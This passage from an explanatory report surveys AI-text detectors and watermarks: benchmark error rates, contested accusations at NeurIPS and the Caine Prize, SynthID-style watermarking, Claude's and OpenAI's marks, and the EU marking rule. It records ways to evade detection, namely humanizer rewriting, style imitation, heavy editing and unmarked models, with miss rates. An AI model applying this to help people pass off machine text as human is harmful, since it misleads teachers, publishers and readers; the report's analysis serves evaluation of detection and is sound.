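Even with those caveats, the results are hard to reconcile with the 2023 view that better models would soon make detection hopeless. Error rates this low require a total variation distance close to 1 between human and AI text, so four strong models still wrote very differently from people on these passages.

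### Imitation and disguise

Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any category. Originality.ai missed up to 21% and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested another way of disguising AI text, by having models imitate a particular writer's style. It took 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote two pieces per author. For one, the model got five of the author's passages and an instruction to write in the same style. For the other, it got only a brief request, such as for a short story about a lost dog.

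| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Imitations of scientists were the hardest to detect. Pangram missed about a quarter of them, including 16 of the 33 written by Gemini. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which probably leaves less room for a person and a model to differ. Some of Pangram's misses were "Mixed" verdicts, meaning part human and part AI. Counting those as detections lowers its overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

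So anyone who pastes five writing samples into a chatbot has perhaps a one in ten chance of getting past the best detector, and a better chance in science. Epoch AI didn't test humanizers or hand editing, either of which might raise the odds.

GPTZero's near tie with Pangram is surprising. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while Emi and Spero say only its original version did. If Epoch AI is right, perplexity is more useful than Pangram's makers suggest.

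### People who use chatbots every day

Some people can detect AI-written text about as well as Pangram. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 articles, half written by journalists and half by AI. In the first batch, four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about the same share of the human ones as AI. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

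A fifth reader, who edited AI text daily, was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four similar readers. By majority vote, the five misjudged only one of 300 articles and never labelled a human article as AI. Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3 of the 150 human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged one. The experts worked without training, feedback or the colour highlighting that students using GLTR had in 2019. They looked for words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", vaguely optimistic endings, and small habits of style. For example, human journalists keep writing "says", while AI text more often uses "notes" or "explains".

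Five hand-picked people are a small sample, and a single expert is much less reliable than the panel. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro model, and none of the humanized ones. Still, the panel's result shows that a publisher with a disputed text could consult several experienced readers as well as run a detection program.

### Non-native writers

Pangram's results for non-native writers are good, but they come mainly from the company itself. Liang and colleagues had found an average false positive rate of 61% when they ran earlier detectors on 91 TOEFL essays. Emi and Spero kept those essays out of Pangram's training data and then tested it on them, and it flagged none. An updated GPTZero flagged 7.7%. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. These results are plausible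 because the training pool included 165,000 texts by learners of English, from which a network can learn that simple English isn't a sign of AI.

Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reported separate results for non-native writers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which used Pangram to measure AI writing in books, mentions that the May 2026 version has a lower false positive rate on non-native English, so earlier versions must have made some of these errors. Requarth, in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, worries that false positives cluster in groups that no validation study has examined. He notes that neither Pangram nor the newsletter platform Substack, which adopted it, seems to have a plan for measuring error rates in actual use.

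### Who changed their practice

Scientific publishers were among the first to act. The American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram on 46,500 abstracts submitted to its journals from 2021 to 2024. Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* reported that 23% of the abstracts and 5% of the peer reviews from 2024 probably contained AI text, and that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed using AI. After the association banned reviewers from using language models, detections fell by half in late 2023, then more than doubled by early 2024. The fall is decent evidence that the detector was finding real AI use, since a ban wouldn't reduce false positives. The association planned to screen all incoming manuscripts and reviews.

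By August 2026, the mood had changed enough that Nature ran a feature headlined *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward*. Book publishers were also using Pangram to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

The boldest use of Pangram was at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose 2026 track for position papers allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The track's chairs reported that Pangram had flagged every part of 28% of the submissions (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without review or a normal right of appeal, and asked those who submitted another 123 to prove that they had followed the rules.

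As a control, the chairs first ran the tool on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT, and none had even half of its text flagged. But Pangram had judged those papers in windows of 250 to 350 words. For their decisions, the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words to avoid flagging a long passage because of a few AI sentences, and they published no equivalent control for the shorter windows. Shorter passages led to more false positives in Jabarian and Imas's test.

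One of the criteria is also odd. A paper with half of its text flagged was rejected if its authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Innocent authors would have done the same, so the flags are the only evidence against those 22 papers.

### Whether a benchmark can convict one writer

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Vauhini Vara then reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had flagged almost all of his story as AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is entirely his own work.

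The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, responded that people misunderstand what "accuracy" means. It depends on the mix of texts in the test, and it can hide either kind of error. She criticised the company for reporting the two error rates in separate posts, one on detecting Gemini's text and the other on false positives in student essays. The second post reports no false positives on 25,996 essays, and Bender regards perfect scores as a warning sign because test texts may have leaked into the training data. Her suspicion has some basis, since Emi and Spero named the same essay collection, PERSUADE, as a source for their 2024 benchmark, although that doesn't prove the company trained on it.

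Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas, who tested detectors independently, both reported the two error rates together, which largely answers the complaint about separate rates. Their figures make a Pangram flag on a long, ordinary text fairly strong evidence of AI writing. But a benchmark gives an average over its texts, and the strength of a flag on one story also depends on the base rate and on how closely the story resembles those texts. Pangram produced no false positives on Epoch AI's 165 human fiction passages by 33 well-known authors, but by the same arithmetic as before, its true rate could still be nearly 2% even for writers like them.

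Bender also sees racism in the affair, with Black authors having to meet impossible standards to prove their credibility. The best reply on the narrower question of whether the detector is biased is a test described in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026). A blogger called Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the Pan African Review published before 2024, and it flagged none. The share of articles flagged rose in 2024 and jumped in 2025 and 2026. If Pangram mistook careful African English for AI writing, it should have flagged the older articles too. However, the test used articles rather than short stories, and an unbiased detector can still produce unfair results if people run it mainly on authors they already doubt.

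deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports a different problem. A reader accused him of using AI because Pangram had flagged a 300-word section of one of his essays as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. DeBoer, who says he never writes or edits with AI, entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram called it entirely human, also with high confidence. Pangram scores text in windows of roughly 300 words, so cutting out a section probably changes what the network sees together. An accuser who tries one section after another also gets many chances at a false positive. A verdict on a whole document deserves more trust than one on an excerpt, and "high confidence" evidently doesn't mean much by itself.

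Detectors can also disagree about real articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors labelled 118 articles differently, and for 108 of them only Pangram's label was AI. GPTZero missed more AI text than Pangram in other tests, which suggests that Pangram was usually right, but nobody knows whether people or AI wrote these articles.

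Some universities remain unconvinced. CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, advised in 2026 against using detectors to assess students. Its warning that predictable phrasing leads to false positives applies less to Pangram than to older tools. Its other reasons would hold even for a much better detector: uploading essays can breach students' privacy, routine checking damages trust, and a wrongly accused student may not know how to contest the accusation. CELT suggests breaking large assignments into stages and having students talk about their work. It admits that documenting the process burdens students and teachers, and that only direct observation can establish whether a student used AI.

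### Text that a person and a model both wrote

All of these tests used passages that were wholly human or wholly AI, but much real writing mixes the two. A student may have ChatGPT tidy her draft, or she may edit a draft that ChatGPT wrote. CELT points out that a detector's score can't distinguish a generated paragraph from one that AI has cleaned up. Testing a detector on mixed writing also requires someone to decide first how much AI help is too much. Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives in education, partly to keep detectors from flagging students who use grammar tools.

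To test which uses of AI Pangram flags, the NeurIPS chairs took ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 alter them in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, but it did flag AI passages that a person had lightly edited. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a human had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the AI's share was 20% or less. These results are roughly what the conference wanted, but ten passages are very few for a decision about 301 papers. The chairs caution that a score of 100% means AI was used in many parts of a paper, not that it wrote every word.

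For the 123 borderline papers, the chairs therefore asked for a version history. Authors had to identify a draft from before they used AI, another from just after its largest edits, and the final paper, and show that the AI had added no new substance. The drafts can help show whether AI supplied the substance, which was the rule's concern and which no detector can measure. The request is strange for someone who used no AI and has no such drafts to compare, though the chairs said they might accept equivalent evidence.

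## Watermarks in Claude's text and the European marking rule

In 2026 several AI companies began to watermark their models' text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider plants in its model's choice of words and can test for later. Detectors, from the GPT-2 ones to Pangram, look for unintended differences between human and machine writing. The computer scientists Fairoze, Garg and Jha, like OpenAI in 2019, expect these differences to shrink as models improve. But even if a model wrote exactly like a person, its provider could use a watermark to make the text recognisable to anyone with the secret key. The impossibility theorem of 2023 still applies, but the watermark deliberately increases the statistical distance between human and machine text, which limits how well detection can work.

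### Green words and red words

The best-known scheme comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and Adobe's website explains the steps. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule uses the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone who knows the rule can reproduce it. The program slightly raises the score of every green word, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a word as usual. The lists change at every step, so "grey" might be green in one sentence and red in the next.

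A bonus of δ multiplies the weight of each green word by e^δ. If the green words had a total probability of G before the bonus, afterwards they have:

G × e^δ / (G × e^δ + 1 − G)

When green words have half of the probability, a bonus of 0.85 raises their share to 70%. But when a single red word has 99% of the probability, the same bonus raises the green share only from 1% to about 2.3%. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where more than one word is likely.

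To test a text, the provider works out the lists again for each position and counts the green words. This requires the secret rule but not the model. If the lists are equal halves, a person who knows nothing about them will use about 100 green words in every 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. Suppose the tester finds 140. The z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is:

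z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.7

The chance of getting at least 140 green words by luck is below one in 100 million. Shorter texts with the same share of green words give much weaker evidence:

| Words | Green words | z | Chance of a count this high without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

These odds assume that each word's colour is an independent coin toss. Repetition breaks that assumption because the same word after the same context always gets the same colour. A careful tester therefore counts a repeated phrase only once.

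A watermark's great advantage over a detector is that its false positive rate depends on the random lists and hardly at all on how people write. In a 200-word essay, a TOEFL candidate with a small vocabulary should be no more likely to get 140 green words than a novelist. At that threshold, a university system that checked 65 million human essays of that length would flag fewer than one on average.

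### Google's tournament and OpenAI's unreleased watermark

The green bonus changes the model's probabilities, so the model sometimes chooses a word that fits slightly worse. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that changes only the source of the randomness. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in Nature in 2024, belongs to the same family and chooses words through a process like a knockout tournament.

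In the simplest version, the program draws two candidate words using the model's ordinary probabilities. A secret key and the preceding words determine a value of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary, and the program picks the candidate with the higher value, or chooses at random if they tie. The full version uses more candidates and several rounds, each with new values. To test a text, the tester averages the values of its words. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

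The values don't depend on what the words mean or how probable they are, so neither candidate is favoured in advance. Averaged over many contexts, each word therefore turns up as often as it would without the watermark. The pattern comes only from contests between different words, where the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the two candidates differ half the time, and the winning value averages 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the candidates are nearly always the same, and the average is about 0.505. A tester would need more than 600 times as many near-certain words to be equally confident.

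Google DeepMind also tested whether the watermark made the writing worse. It served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Ratings measure the quality of prose only roughly, but these results match what the mathematics predicts. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected complaints made in August 2026 that watermarks degrade AI writing.

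OpenAI also had a text watermark but for years chose not to use it. The company confirmed this in August 2024, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the project. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI said that its test worked well despite small changes to a text but was "trivial" to get around for someone willing to make larger ones. The company also worried that watermarking could unfairly affect some groups, such as non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Unlike the TOEFL candidates in Liang's study, these people would have used ChatGPT, though for a purpose many teachers would accept.

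OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to watermark ChatGPT's text. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the Journal's account of two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking was bad for business and also ineffective, because a determined cheat could switch to another company's model.

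### What the European rule requires

A law that covers every provider removes much of the commercial objection. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can identify it as artificial. The marking must work as well as is technically feasible. The article exempts AI that only assists with standard editing.

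The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply immediately. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that companies don't have to mark material that was in circulation before August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

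The law does not prescribe a technique, but a code of practice adds some detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, judged it adequate. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) stresses that the code is voluntary. Companies do benefit from signing, because enforcement will then focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

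About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's November list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that serve the European market must follow the law whether or not they sign, but outsiders know less about how those that haven't signed intend to comply.

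Businesses that use AI systems have separate duties, such as labeling deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest. These labels are meant for readers, unlike the provider's machine-readable mark.

### Which chatbots mark their text

Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed the code in July 2026 and explained its plans in August. Text from Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August would carry a watermark from the first day. The watermark would apply worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to one region. The company was still working on support for older models that month and expected to add it over the following months.

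Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. It doesn't use green and red lists. The key and a few preceding words determine word choices that would otherwise depend on an arbitrary random number. Anthropic says that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and that the watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation.

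By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models whose text carries the watermark, from the old Claude Opus 3 to the new Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older ones (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not carry it reliably under non-default sampling settings. The watermark appears in text from the chatbot, the coding tool Claude Code and the service for developers, and from supported models that customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

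Few people can test text for the watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses that need to check their own output. A university could therefore apply, but a student or novelist accused of using Claude apparently couldn't. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

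OpenAI was more hesitant. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, it called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Its watermark, textGrain, would reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that developers anywhere could turn it on for some models, but that it would be off by default. OpenAI limited its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. It also planned to release the technology as open source. In OpenAI's own comparisons, textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but OpenAI published no figures for them.

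The two companies' choices have different effects outside Europe. An American student who copies an essay from Claude now copies a watermark with it, while one who copies from ChatGPT probably doesn't, unless OpenAI extends the European default.

Google had the longest experience with text watermarks, and by August 2026 it had built SynthID into Gemini's production systems and released code for the text version, according to InfoQ (2026). On 7 October, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public website for checking whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, says the site checks photos, video and audio but doesn't mention text, so it may not be the text checker teachers have wanted since ChatGPT appeared.

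Files are easier to mark because a provider can attach a signed record to them. The common standard is C2PA, which Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers also use. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that the record states where a file came from and that its cryptographic signature can reveal tampering. Claude adds one to supported image files, and anyone can read it with a free checker. However, the record is separate from the content, so a file can lose it in ordinary handling, and a paragraph pasted into an essay never had one.

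### What a positive or negative test means

OpenAI's published figures are much less impressive than the example of 140 green words. With a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of passages of 400 tokens. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to phrase things. Once a quarter of the words had changed, detection fell to 17%.

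OpenAI hasn't published how far detection would fall at a stricter threshold. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of the same width, a rough estimate is that cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce detection of the 400-token passages from 95% to about 60%. Detection would be higher for longer documents, so a watermark is much more useful for a term paper than for a paragraph or a short exam answer.

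Anthropic gives no comparable detection rates for Claude, but it describes the same weakness. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't affect the choice of word. Code also carries less of the watermark than ordinary prose, although comments allow more choice of wording.

A positive result also doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) highlighted Anthropic's warning that text may test positive even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic's later explanation suggests that proofreading is less likely than translation to cause this. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected. In a translation, Claude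 chooses every word, so the watermark is at full strength even though the ideas are someone else's. The test can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* similarly argues that Claude's marking is narrower than the coverage of it suggested.

For a teacher, a strong positive result is therefore good evidence that Claude processed the text, and quite possibly better evidence than a detector's score. Whether the student broke a rule depends on what the rule allows. Such a result makes it fairly easy to enforce a ban on all AI use, but not a rule that allows translation or editing.

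A negative result is far less informative, since each company's test finds only its own watermark. If a class's AI-written essays came in equal parts from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a model with no watermark, even a perfect test for Claude would find only a quarter of them. Running all three companies' tests would still miss the quarter from the unmarked model. Willison's objection from 2024 therefore still holds under the European rule, at least in part. The rule makes it harder for a large company to win European customers by leaving its text unmarked, but people can still find unmarked models, including some they can run on their own computers.

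A detector may also find no watermark because the text is too short, has been edited too heavily, or dates from before the model had one. Researchers study how watermarks can be deliberately removed or forged, and neither a missing mark nor a detected one is conclusive. Anthropic warns that a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. An honest writer accused of using AI can't clear herself with a negative result, even if a university agrees to run the test, and would still need drafts or some other record of her work.
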